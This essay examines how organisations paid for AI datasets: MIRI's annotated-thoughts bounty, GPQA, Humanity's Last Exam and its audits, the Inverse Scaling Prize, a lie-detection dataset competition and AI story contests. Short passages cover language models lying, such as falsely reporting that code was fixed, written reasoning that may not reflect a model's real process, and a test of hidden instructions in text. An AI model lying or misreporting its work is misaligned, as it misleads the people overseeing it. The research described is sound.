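The sample in the announcement takes place at a magical academy under attack by zombies. The player's character has just heard a shout and asked their roommate, Lior, what it was. Before answering, the game master works out that another student, Morven, shouted on discovering a zombie and will attack it with fire. Lior recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The game master then writes the text for the player, in which Lior says it sounded like Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to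 go up in flames. The player types, "Should we go see what's going on? Or is that too dangerous?" The game master notes that the player is talking to Lior, and restates the question as part of the story.

Punctuation separates the kinds of thought. Reasoning about events inside the fictional world, such as who shouted, is in plain text. Reasoning about the story as a story, such as a note that the shout introduces the premise, goes in parentheses. Square brackets mark facts that the game master must remember, such as Morven being a fire mage. Writers could also use curly braces when the game master realises that the story has stalled and decides to back up. One person who tried the format found that choosing the right brackets took a separate thought each time.

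MIRI expected a step to average about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story. A full run of 1,000 steps would come to about 300,000 words, the length of *A Game of Thrones*, with about 50,000 words of story, the length of a short novel. The story had to be coherent but didn't need to be good enough to publish.

### From $20,000 a run to $10 a step

MIRI initially offered $20,000 for each of the first ten complete runs it accepted, plus $1 million for anyone who could show how to produce 100 more. It kept sole discretion over both payments. Besides advancing costs, it offered some promising applicants office space and weekly check-ins. People who wanted this help first had to write two steps they considered good, one borderline and one bad, with comments. This tested whether they understood the standard before they wrote hundreds of pages.

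By January 2022 MIRI was also paying $20 a step for partial runs that met its standard, for at least the first 5,000 steps. The first partial run it accepted came from a team represented by Vanilla_cabs. The run had 266 steps, worth $5,320, and MIRI shared it as an example for other writers.

In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and set a rate of $10 a step for new runs. Runs it had approved for full production before January 2023 kept their old rate. MIRI doesn't say in the update whether writers had claimed all ten prizes.

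Under the later terms in MIRI's guide, new writers went through a paid trial. They earned $100 for reading the guidelines and submitting six to eight steps with a short outline of the story. If the reviewers liked the sample, the writer earned $50 for five more steps and received detailed feedback. Successful applicants then got a contract at $10 a step, paid monthly or every 100 steps. The blog Astral Codex Ten advertised the $100 offer in *Open Thread 262*.

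The table converts these offers using MIRI's own estimates of 300 words a step and two months' work a run.

| Offer | Per step | Per word | Per author-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 for a complete run (November 2021) | $20 | 6.7 cents | $10,000 |
| $1 million for 100 runs (November 2021) | $10 | 3.3 cents | $5,000, including management costs |
| Partial runs (by January 2022) | $20 | 6.7 cents | $10,000 |
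| First paid sample, $100 for 6 to 8 steps | $12.50 to $16.67 | 4.2 to 5.6 cents | Not applicable |
| Second paid sample, $50 for 5 steps | $10 | 3.3 cents | Not applicable |
| Continuing contract (from March 2023) | $10 | 3.3 cents | $5,000 |

The $10 rate was therefore at least as high as MIRI's original price for bulk work. But the $1 million was meant to cover an organiser's costs and profit as well as the writers' pay. Under the later contract, the writer received the whole $10, and MIRI had to pay separately for recruitment and review.

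### How good the pay was

The monthly figures depend on writers working very fast. An author must write about 7,000 words every working day, or nearly 900 an hour, to finish 300,000 words in two months. The writers in the $20,000 commission described earlier produce 200 words an hour. At that speed, a run would take 1,500 hours and pay about $13 an hour at the higher rate or less than $7 at the lower one. Rough notes are quicker to write than polished dialogue, so the true speed is probably somewhere in between.

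The 266 steps are the only evidence of how fast people worked. One full-time author at MIRI's pace would have written them in about 16 days. Vanilla_cabs's team finished them by 19 January 2022, about seven weeks after the announcement, but may have started late or worked part-time.

Readers of the announcement disagreed about the pay. One pointed out that 3.3 cents a word was well below the 6 to 10 cents that most publications paid, and that such an odd project would do little for a writer's career. Another, Ronny Fernandez, offered to play the game master for a dollar a step because it sounded like fun. Finding people who enjoyed the work may have mattered more than raising the rate, though someone who enjoys writing ten steps may not enjoy writing 1,000.

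A lower rate could also be the better offer for a cautious writer. Under the original bounty, someone who thought they had a 50 per cent chance of having a complete run accepted could expect $10,000 on average for two months' work. The later contract paid $10,000 for the same work, in instalments. MIRI still had sole discretion over payment, but a writer paid every 100 steps risked going unpaid for at most about $1,000 of work at a time.

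### Objections to the length

Most of the early criticism appeared in comments on the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. The most detailed came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, who offered to help with the training for free. She objected to the 1,000-step length of each story because language models at the time could handle only about 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly five steps. She expected many short, varied stories to train a better model than a few long ones.

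Biderman also thought long runs would be harder to buy. Far more people can write 60 pages than 600, and if someone drops out halfway, the buyer loses 30 pages on the shorter run and 300 on the longer one. Another commenter called the offer a lottery, because a writer could finish a good run and find that others had taken all ten prizes. A creative writing teacher with a full-time job saw little hope of beating ten people who had more free time. Theory predicts this problem with a capped bounty, since writers end up competing on speed.

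Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the length on three grounds. He thought long stories were easier to write per step, because an author can choose a premise and improvise, while a complete story in 100 steps needs a careful plot. He also expected future models to read much longer texts, and wanted the dataset to remain useful for them. Finally, the project was partly about long-range coherence, which models can't learn from short stories. But he was open to shorter runs and suggested, without committing MIRI, that it might pay $2,000 each for the first 50 runs of 100 steps.

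He was right that models would soon process far more than 2,048 tokens, but the length made it harder to finish the dataset in time for someone to use it.

Two recent graduates, Matt and Rudolf, considered the bounty in 2022 as a first project for a company that would supply data to alignment researchers. They explain in *Why we're not founding a human data for alignment org* that they turned it down partly because of the length. They expected a run to take an author at least three months, so the pay would come to about $6,700 a month at the higher rate and $3,300 at the lower one. MIRI told them by email that the authors who wrote good steps also didn't mind writing many, and Matt and Rudolf accepted that they might have overestimated the problem. But MIRI was describing people who had already agreed to work on a very long project, so its observation doesn't show how many good writers stayed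 away.

Long runs benefit the buyer by spreading the cost of finding each writer over more text. Suppose one applicant in five passes the first paid sample, close to the proportion of trained writers who qualified in Nangia and colleagues' trial. Finding one writer then costs $550 in samples. That adds 55 cents a step if the writer completes 1,000 steps, but $5.50 a step if they stop after 100.

### Cheaper ways to start

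Several commenters thought that MIRI should test the idea before spending so much. Biderman objected that a project costing more than a million dollars and taking years was too large to call a pilot. Another commenter had tried adding information such as book titles and web addresses at random positions in pretraining text, so that researchers could have the model predict what kind of document it was processing. The results were modest, but the labels cost almost nothing. This commenter argued that a few short examples should quickly show how much progress to expect, because the benefits of fine-tuning grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

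Others suggested paying authors of online fiction to annotate stories they had already written. This would save little writing, because thoughts make up five sixths of a run. One person who tried annotating finished text found it much harder than writing the thoughts first and then the passage that followed from them. Annotating finished stories would also produce after-the-fact explanations, which MIRI didn't want.

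Even thoughts written first might be rationalisations if the author has already decided what will happen. Two people wrote MIRI's sample run, and they reduced this problem by taking turns, with one writing the thoughts and the other writing the text that followed. If the thoughts left out something important, the second writer noticed immediately, so this check needed no separate reviewer. MIRI's guide allowed two authors to share a run but didn't require it.

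As a further test, a commenter proposed that MIRI hide the thoughts in a finished run, pay a second team to invent replacements, and see whether judges could tell the two sets apart. If they couldn't, MIRI would have no way to know whether it was getting what it paid for.

Even if every author recorded their thoughts faithfully, a model trained on them might write convincing thoughts that have nothing to do with how it produces the story. MIRI planned to test for this by changing the thoughts and checking whether the story followed. Such a test can show that the written thoughts influence the story, but not that they include everything that influences it.

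### Buying the data from a company

Commenters also asked why MIRI didn't go to a company such as Surge AI or Scale AI, which already recruited and managed people to produce data. One of them was not convinced that annotated adventures would be useful, but thought that learning to collect rich human data at scale was probably the most valuable part of the project. This is a reasonable defence of an experiment whose dataset might fail, but only if the buyer gets better at collecting data and can use what it learned again.

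Matt and Rudolf interviewed about 15 alignment researchers to gauge the broader need for human data. *Why we're not founding a human data for alignment org* concludes that existing suppliers, Surge in particular, served researchers well enough to leave little room for a new company. But using a supplier still left researchers with most of the work. OpenAI hired contractors through Surge for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, and one person there estimated that data collection still took about 60 per cent of the team's effort. One researcher found that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than doing the task.

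Matt and Rudolf objected to MIRI's bounty mainly because its plans for using the dataset were vague. The researchers they interviewed had told them that a good dataset usually starts with a clear idea of its use. Matt and Rudolf also disliked staking a new company on one person's judgement. Rudolf spoke briefly to Yudkowsky about long-range coherence, a central requirement, but they didn't reach a shared understanding of what it meant. This gave Matt and Rudolf good reason to fear that their work would be rejected, whatever the price offered.

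### Closure and missing results

MIRI stopped recruiting writers on 12 October 2023 and shut the project down in May 2024. The writers' guide gives the closing date as 31 May 2023, but the year must be wrong, because MIRI was still accepting new writers that summer. The updated announcement gives the year as 2024.

MIRI (2024) explained the decision in its newsletter. It had hoped to create a new type of training data that would make models show more of their inner workings, and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. The field had also changed, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later.

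The newsletter thanks many writers and support staff, and the March 2023 update refers to runs still in production, so people clearly wrote more than the first 266 steps. But the announcement, guide and newsletter don't give the number of runs finished, released or used to train a model, and they report no training results. Without those counts, it is impossible to calculate the acceptance rate or the cost per useful token. The price of 3.3 to 6.7 cents a word covers only what MIRI offered writers, so it isn't comparable with the full cost of another dataset.

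### Incentives, management and timing

The original incentives were poor because a writer had to risk months of work on one organisation's judgement, and the number of prizes was limited. MIRI fixed much of this within two months by paying for partial runs, and the later paid samples let both sides find out early whether a writer was suitable. A per-step rate rewards short steps. One early experimenter averaged 185 words a step, which at $10 a step would pay 5.4 cents a word instead of 3.3. However, MIRI did not report problems with short steps or invented thoughts.

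The project still closed after more than a year on the improved contract, which suggests that the form of payment wasn't the main reason it failed. This evidence is weak, because the bad terms may have driven away good writers at the start, when interest was highest. MIRI paid both rates at once for a time, but a writer's rate depended on when the run had started, so this wasn't a fair comparison of the two contracts.

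Management seems to have been a bigger obstacle. MIRI said its main limit was a shortage of people who could lead projects, and it designed the $1 million offer partly to find one. The bounty therefore had to attract both a good story and a good manager, which require different skills. When no one took over the work, MIRI had to recruit, train and review writers itself. Its guide warned them that the reviewers were "pretty busy" and had little time for general questions.

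At 250 words a minute, one complete run takes 20 hours to read, and 100 runs take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work with no time for feedback or second drafts. A higher rate for writers would have increased the load on each reviewer if it had brought in more submissions without more reviewers.

Even if everything else had gone well, timing may have made the dataset less valuable. In January 2022, two months after the announcement, researchers at Google showed that large models could write out intermediate reasoning when given a few worked examples, and that doing so improved their answers on reasoning tasks. Researchers could now get visible reasoning from a model without buying 30 million words of it, which made it much cheaper to study whether such reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

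MIRI had estimated that 100 runs would take 20 author-years, so finishing them within a year would have required about 20 full-time writers from the start. By the same estimate, the first ten runs would have taken only about 20 author-months. Ten writers could have finished them in two months, early enough for MIRI to judge whether the next 100 were worth buying.

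## Prizes and bonuses for expert-written questions and test sets

Test questions are easier to audit than one of MIRI's runs, which a reviewer could spend 20 hours reading without learning whether the author's thoughts were genuine. A question usually fits on a page and comes with an answer, so the buyer can pay other people to attempt it without seeing that answer, then pay the writer based on their results.

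### GPQA: experts succeed, outsiders fail

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in 2023. They wanted to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. This requires questions with known answers that an intelligent person can't easily check alone.

They hired 61 contractors who held doctorates or were studying for them, through Upwork, the marketplace formerly called oDesk. Each question went through five steps:

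1. An expert wrote a question with four possible answers and an explanation of the right one.
2. A second expert in the same field answered it and suggested improvements.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. A third expert in the field answered the new version.
5. Three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it, using any website they liked but no AI assistant.

The experts agreed with the writer's answer 65 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The outsiders spent more than half an hour on each question on average but were right only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

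Writers earned bonuses when experts answered their questions correctly and when outsiders answered them wrongly. The first bonus encourages clear wording and a correct answer key, because an expert is unlikely to make the same mistake as the writer. The second encourages questions that outsiders can't answer with a web search. The people answering also earned bonuses for being right. Without those, outsiders could have clicked at random, and their wrong answers wouldn't have shown how hard the questions were.

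How a buyer combines the writer's two bonuses matters a good deal. In a hypothetical example, one rule pays the writer $20 for each of two experts who matches the key and $20 for each of three outsiders who doesn't. Another pays $100 only if both experts match the key and at least two outsiders don't.

| Question | Chance an expert matches the key | Chance an outsider matches the key | Average pay, separate bonuses | Average pay, joint bonus |
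|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a correct key | 80% | 34% | $72 | $47 |
| Easy, with a correct key | 95% | 90% | $44 | $3 |
| Wrong key | 10% | 10% | $58 | $1 |

With separate bonuses, a question with a wrong answer key earns more than an easy question with a correct key, because nearly all the outsiders' answers are marked wrong. The joint bonus removes that reward, but it is risky for honest writers, who would earn nothing from more than half of their good questions. A buyer might therefore offer small versions of both schemes.

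This checking is expensive. The outsiders alone must have spent more than 670 hours on the 448 questions. Some of the experts' disagreement came from their own errors, so writers sometimes lost a bonus on a sound question.

### Humanity's Last Exam: large prizes behind a model filter

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI wanted a much larger set covering many more subjects. They invited anyone to submit questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Everyone whose question entered the dataset could also become a co-author of the paper.

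The organisers tested each submission on leading models before any person reviewed it. A question that required a written answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Scale AI says that human review reduced these to 3,000 for the first public release. The organisers later cut the set to 2,500.

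The prizes averaged about $7 per attempt, so few people can have taken part for the expected money alone. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a contributor whose question was accepted but won no prize says he was glad to have his name on an important paper. More than 1,000 other people became co-authors. Authorship costs an organiser almost nothing, and academics value it, as TopCoder's programmers valued their public ratings.

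The same contributor found it harder than he expected to get questions past the filter. Often several models got a question wrong but one got it right, which ruled the question out. His son suggested asking for hyperfactorials, which are very large products of powers, and every model got some fairly small ones wrong. The human reviewers rejected the question as too simple. They also excluded trick questions and plain calculations, regardless of how the models did.

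The organisers did not require reviewers to verify a full explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. Reviewers can spot a trivial question at a glance, but checking an answer in advanced chemistry may take an hour.

### Why the filter collects wrong answers

A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep nearly every question with a wrong answer key, while removing most sound ones. When the key is wrong, a model is marked wrong if it answers correctly, and also if it makes any mistake other than the writer's.

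Suppose people submit 10,000 questions and 5 per cent have wrong answer keys. The models all fail 15 per cent of the 9,500 sound questions (1,425) and are all marked wrong on 95 per cent of the 500 faulty ones (475). The filter therefore passes 19 per cent of submissions, close to the actual rate for Humanity's Last Exam, and raises the share with wrong keys from 5 to 25 per cent. These error rates are assumptions, so the match in pass rates doesn't show that a quarter of the real questions had wrong keys at that stage.

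The problem gets worse as models improve. If they fail only 5 per cent of the sound questions, 475 of those remain alongside 475 faulty ones, so half the questions the buyer receives are faulty.

The payment rule gives writers little reason to correct a wrong answer. A writer who miscalculates sees every model fail and may conclude that the question is excellent. If the models all agree on a different answer, a careful writer will recheck the calculation, but finding the mistake means losing the chance of a prize. GPQA's rule gives writers a financial reason to check, because they earn bonuses when experts' answers match theirs and would expect to lose those bonuses if their own answer were wrong.

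Independent experts remove most of the faulty questions. Suppose one expert answers the 1,900 remaining questions and matches a correct key 65 per cent of the time, as GPQA's experts did overall, and a wrong key 10 per cent of the time. If the buyer keeps only the questions on which the expert agrees with the key, the share of wrong keys falls from 25 to about 5 per cent. Requiring a second expert to agree as well lowers it to less than 1 per cent. But the buyer also loses 35 per cent of the sound questions with one expert and 58 per cent with two. This assumes that the experts don't share the writer's misconception, which may be too hopeful in a small field.

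If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour per question, checking all 13,000 questions once would cost $650,000, more than the whole prize pool. Checking only the 3,000 shortlisted questions would cost $150,000. The organisers could have paid for an independent attempt at every question they published by spending 30 per cent of the prize money on checking instead.

### What the audits found

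In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 per cent of them, give or take 3.7 points. The company combined human review with its own AI tools, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

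One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key was oganesson. Scientists have made only about five atoms of it, chemists predict that it would be a solid, and papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter. Another question was how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer in the key was one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert concluded that this limit applied only to vials and that the pharmacist should use an ampoule immediately, an answer that would have been marked wrong.

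FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentives used to build the dataset. The audit can't prove this. Nobody checked the questions the filter rejected, and without them it is impossible to separate the filter's effect from the ordinary error rate of people writing very difficult questions. FutureHouse also had some interest in the result, since it had noticed the errors while testing its own agent on the questions.

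The organisers responded by commissioning their own check of the biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers, compared with 15.4 per cent in their broader audit of the public questions. The 18 per cent figure would rise to 25 per cent if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may come from how each side counted. Phan and colleagues also argue that similar levels of disagreement are normal in difficult expert-written tests, and that doctors often disagree on complex health questions.

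This is a fair objection to calling every disputed answer wrong, but the questions are still unsuitable for a test that marks one answer as correct. Reviewers had instructions to accept only questions with a single objective answer.

The organisers had already run a bug bounty, inviting the public to report faulty questions, and they set up a continuing version of the dataset called HLE-Rolling. FutureHouse released its own vetted subset of 149 chemistry and biology questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most thorough correction so far. It covered all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, while several models each attempted the question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then made the final decision. In the second stage,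 two independent teams proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and another expert chose between the repairs or combined them.

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as first published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then certified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The table doesn't mean that 73 per cent of the answers were wrong, because some revisions fixed notation and the explanations contained more errors than the answers did. About half of the questions that failed the first stage had a valid answer, and in biology and medicine 38 per cent had a definitely invalid one. Answers that needed correcting were usually incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted. In engineering and the humanities, the experts left most of the problem questions unresolved because they had no reliable way to settle them.

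One of the corrected answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was less than 100 per cent of the time, because chips introduce small rounding differences. The correct answer is exactly 100 per cent, because the question was about the theoretical rate.

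Eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected dataset than on the original. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Some of this gain may come from the method, because the reviewers could see the models' answers and may have favoured them. Alibaba also develops models. Still, Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or key. This suggests a cheap way to direct expert checking, in which buyers could pay someone to look first at questions where several models confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key.

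The prize pool works out to $200 for each of the 2,500 questions, $276 for each of the 1,811 that Alibaba certified, and $749 for each of the 668 that needed no changes. These figures exclude the cost of running the project, reviewing the submissions and making the repairs.

Hard questions also become easier for newer models. In July 2025, six months after the first paper appeared, xAI announced that its Grok 4 model had scored 44.4 per cent on questions selected because earlier models had failed them. A buyer who pays for questions that current models can't answer may get only a year or two of use from them as a hard test. A question with a wrong answer key is never useful, but a correct one can still test basic competence once models find it easy.

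### The Inverse Scaling Prize: a contest that kept most of its money

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. A 2022 contest offered prizes for small test sets on which larger models did worse, because such failures might reveal harmful habits learned in training. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* listed a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes. Open Philanthropy recommended a $49,500 grant to the nonprofit FAR AI to support the contest.

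Each entry needed at least 300 examples with correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Entrants could look for tasks that exploited some quirk of GPT-3, but they had no access to the private models and so couldn't tune their examples to them.

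McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, count 99 submissions over two rounds, some of which were improved versions of earlier ones.

| Prize | Offered | Awarded | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand, $100,000 | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Second, $20,000 | 5 | 0 | $0 |
| Third, $5,000 | 10 | 11 | $55,000 |

Many entries showed larger models doing worse, but the top prizes also required convincing evidence that the failure would have serious consequences in the real world. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that no entry had provided it. In one winning task, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, and larger models tended to correct the mistake. This might matter if models also ignore new information that contradicts what they learned in training, but the task doesn't show that they do.

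The organisers set an absolute standard, which kept them from spending $200,000 on results they considered less important but shifted the risk to entrants. The prizes averaged about $556 per submission, and it was hard to predict how the judges would interpret "real-world implications". An organiser who wants people to attempt the harder goal could pay for a convincing demonstration as a second stage, after a team has found a promising effect.

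After the first round, the organisers gave entrants their results, reviewers' comments and early prize decisions, so they could improve their work for the second round. Two first-round winners did so. Similar feedback helped Nangia and colleagues' question writers, but this contest had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much it helped here.

McKenzie and colleagues also recognised that a task could appear to succeed because its answers were wrong. If all the answers to a set of simple true-or-false questions were reversed, larger models would almost certainly score worse, because they would give the correct answer more often. The organisers therefore had contractors answer at least 50 examples from each winning task, and their answers matched the entrants' 98 to 100 per cent of the time. This check was cheap because people found the tasks easy. The equivalent check for Humanity's Last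 Exam needed specialists in every field.

A test can have correct answers and still be a bad test. One reader of the results pointed out that in a winning task on modus tollens, a rule of logic, the correct answer seemed always to be "yes", so a model could pass without understanding the logic. Another reader examined a task in which models were supposed to ignore an instruction hidden in the text. One OpenAI model failed on the original wording but behaved correctly when "sentences" was changed to "inputs" in the instructions. Entrants who try many phrasings and submit the one that produces the desired failure are selecting for accidents of wording, much as a filter for difficult questions selects for wrong answer keys. Testing on private models guards against this only if those models react to the wording differently from the models the entrants used.

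Some of the trends later reversed. Google's largest PaLM models did better than its medium-sized ones on several winning tasks, and GPT-4 answered nearly all the questions in a repetitive algebra task correctly. The contest had paid for evidence of trends before anyone could test the next generation of models. The datasets were still scientifically useful because they showed that a trend among smaller models can be a poor guide to larger ones.

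The 11 winning sets contain about 37,500 examples, which works out to an average of $1.47 in prize money per example. This average is a poor guide to the price of a useful test because more than half of the examples come from a single task about rounding numbers. Paying by the example would have encouraged people to write more rounding questions.

### A stipend first, then payment on delivery

A 2026 competition to develop lie detectors for language models paid dataset builders in two stages. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* sets out the terms. The research group offered them jointly with the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers access to the internals of large models. Teams submitted proposals of up to 4,500 characters by 31 March. Each selected team received $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, then agreed a dataset specification with the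 organisers. Teams that met their specification would receive another $15,000 and co-authorship of the final report.

Teams had to submit a set of conversations in which a model lies, each labelled to show whether the last reply is a lie. The model had to generate the lies itself, so teams were paid mainly for inventing situations and checking labels. They also had to submit any specially trained models and a report of up to four pages, and keep the data private until the competition ended. Liars' Bench already had 72,863 examples from four models, so the organisers asked for new kinds of lie that would be hard to catch with current detectors.

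Compared with an open prize, this contract moves much of the risk to the organisers. A team that fails costs them up to $12,000, and one that succeeds costs up to $27,000. If they selected five teams and three delivered, they could spend $105,000, or $35,000 per dataset. The Inverse Scaling Prize paid $5,000 per dataset, but entrants received nothing for many of the test sets they built. A team with a 70 per cent chance of meeting the specification could expect $20,500 in cash, nearly half of it guaranteed.

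The pay was still modest for specialist work. Teams had about 11 weeks between the proposal deadline and submission on 15 June. Two people working full-time would have earned about $28 an hour if they succeeded and $11 if they didn't. The guaranteed stipend made it possible for people without savings to take part, but someone who could earn more as a contractor would have needed another reason to apply, such as interest in the research.

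Agreeing on the specification after selection lets both sides discuss a concrete plan instead of a general rule. It also reduces the risk of working for months towards a misunderstood standard, which MIRI's applicants faced. However, the buyer must choose teams mainly from a short proposal and their past work, and someone who writes a good proposal may not build a good dataset.

Asking for lies that detectors miss creates the same problem as the exam filter. Suppose a model says that it fixed some code when the code still doesn't work. Under the competition's rules, this is a lie if the model had seen the failed tests, because the statement contradicts what the model appears to believe, but it is an honest mistake if the model had misread the results. If a dataset labels the mistake as a lie, a detector that correctly treats it as honest will appear to have missed a lie, so mislabelled examples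 make the dataset look more difficult.

The organisers tried to address this at the start. They defined a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and measured belief by whether the model answers consistently when nothing in the conversation pushes it to lie. Each proposal had to explain how the team would verify its labels. Under a stronger contract, part of the $15,000 would depend on the results when an independent team repeated that test on a random sample. The rest could reward difficulty, but only for examples whose labels passed.

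The detector stage went ahead as Aletheia's Quest. According to EleutherAI, which took part, 19 teams competed over four weeks, with models from three families.

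## Writing competitions for stories about well-behaved AI

Stories can't be marked against a correct answer, so the organisers of a story contest must rely on someone's taste or find a substitute for it. They must also decide whether they want stories for people to read or for models to train on, because fiction that warns people about AI usually needs an AI that goes wrong, while buyers of training text mostly want one that behaves well.

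### Fables for human readers

The 2023 AI Fables contest was for short stories that would teach human readers ideas from AI safety, such as why a very intelligent system need not share human values. According to *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest*, the judges would ignore spelling mistakes and anything after the first 6,000 words. Entrants could submit old stories or nominate other people's.

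The contest attracted 33 to 40 entries in about two months, depending on how one counts them. The advertised prizes totaled $3,000, or $75 to $91 per entry. A magazine that pays 6 to 10 cents a word would pay $360 to $600 for a 6,000-word story. The winner was Richard Ngo's *The King and the Golem*, about how hard it is to establish that anyone or anything deserves trust.

The organiser also invited some authors to a writing retreat in Oxford. They wrote about 21 more stories and scripts there, at least half as many as the open contest attracted. Travel and lodging probably made each piece more expensive than a contest entry, but the organiser could discuss drafts with the writers.

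Several commenters worried that few people would read the stories. One, who had won prizes in two similar contests, thought even winning stories usually fail to circulate widely, and suggested adapting something already popular. A buyer of training text doesn't have this problem, since a model can be trained on a story that nobody reads. Another commenter asked why there were no prizes for fiction about the future people want with AI, an idea that later projects took up.

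### Five thousand novels

The organisers of these competitions call their approach hyperstition. *Machining Friction*, by the educator and AI researcher Rachel Horst, traces the word to the philosopher Nick Land and his circle, who used it for fictions that help to make themselves real.

Aaron Silverbook wanted to produce stories about well-behaved AI on a large scale. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that training sets contained about 700 million words of fiction in which AI misbehaves and 300 million in which it behaves. A model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he thought he could double the amount of fiction about well-behaved AI for about $7,000. The blog Astral Codex Ten gave him $5,000, although its author had co-written a sceptical post about the idea (*ACX Grants Results 2025*).

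Silverbook first asked the blog's readers for plots. They sent about 200, but most gave the model too little guidance on how the story should begin, develop and end, according to his progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*. When models invented their own plots, the stories didn't follow through on what they had set up and ran too long. He therefore used summaries of existing works to produce 5,000 novels, including one in which Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion.

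Silverbook followed this with 40,000 short stories about benevolent angelic beings. Some principles were hard to dramatise. A story about resisting racism, for example, needs a racist character. Training a model on the stories had a mildly positive effect, according to *Special persona training hyperstition progress report 2*, but dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better. Silverbook suspects that his stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for training. If he is right, a contest judged on literary merit may select texts that are less useful for training.

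### Hyperstition for Good

In spring 2026 two groups concerned with how AI treats animals, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures, ran a contest called Hyperstition for Good. Entrants typed a prompt into a website, and a model wrote an essay or story from it. Entries were free and unlimited, took about 30 seconds each and required no account. On the entry page, *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, the organisers asked for concrete scenarios in which an AI protects animals, digital minds or other beings that may be sentient.

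Software checked that the prompt was on topic, varied the style at random, cleaned up common AI phrasing and gave the finished piece a compassion score. The organisers planned to offer the highest-scoring pieces to AI laboratories for midtraining. They described the $5,000 in prizes both as a reward for the best-written pieces and as one for the highest-scoring pieces, which may not be the same.

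The score came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. As such a model reads a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. Texts about similar things tend to produce similar lists. The organisers described their score as a direction in this space, but their announcement did not explain how they found it. A common method has three steps:

1. Run a set of compassionate texts and a set of indifferent ones through the model, and average the hidden states of each set.
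2. Subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u* that points from indifference towards compassion.
3. For a new text of *n* tokens with hidden states *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, measure how far each one lies along *u*, and take the average:

score = (*h*₁ · *u* + *h*₂ · *u* + … + *h*ₙ · *u*)/*n*.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers instead of 4,096, and the averages were (4, 3) for compassionate texts and (1, −1) for indifferent ones. The difference is (3, 4), so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). A new text with an average state of (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The compassionate texts average 4.8 and the indifferent ones −0.2, so the new text falls a little below the midpoint of 2.3.

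An average of this kind favours texts that stay on one subject. If explicit moral language scores 50 and ordinary narrative scores 15, a story that is one-fifth moral language averages 22, while a sermon that is 95 per cent moral language averages 48. The story may contain a better argument, but it scores lower because it also has to describe settings and everyday actions.

The direction also reflects any other difference between the two sets of examples. If a model wrote most of the compassionate texts and people wrote most of the indifferent ones, the score would partly measure whether a text sounds machine-written.

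### An entrant tests the score

An entrant named Contreras Malagón compared the scores of four texts he had generated on the website, two he had written himself, and the top entry on the public leaderboard at the time.

| Text | How it was made | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's top entry | Generated by an anonymous user | 50.16 |
| Personal narrative | Generated | 37.39 |
| Academic essay | Generated | 37.07 |
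| Poetic piece | Generated | 32.78 |
| Journalistic piece | Generated | 25.23 |
| Liturgical prose | Written by Contreras Malagón | 21.98 |
| Story of an ethical dilemma | Written by Contreras Malagón | 20.63 |

He concluded that the score favours machine-written prose. His evidence was seven texts chosen by one critic, only two of them by a human author. If authorship made no difference, those two would still take the bottom two places about one time in 21. They were also unusual. In the lowest-scoring one, an AI trying to help children with brain cancer carries out a toxicology trial that kills 200 monkeys, and refuses to excuse its actions.

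A low compassion score for that story is not obviously a mistake, but it may have conflicted with the organisers' own advice. They had told entrants that the best pieces show an AI working through real moral complexity, and this story appears to do so.

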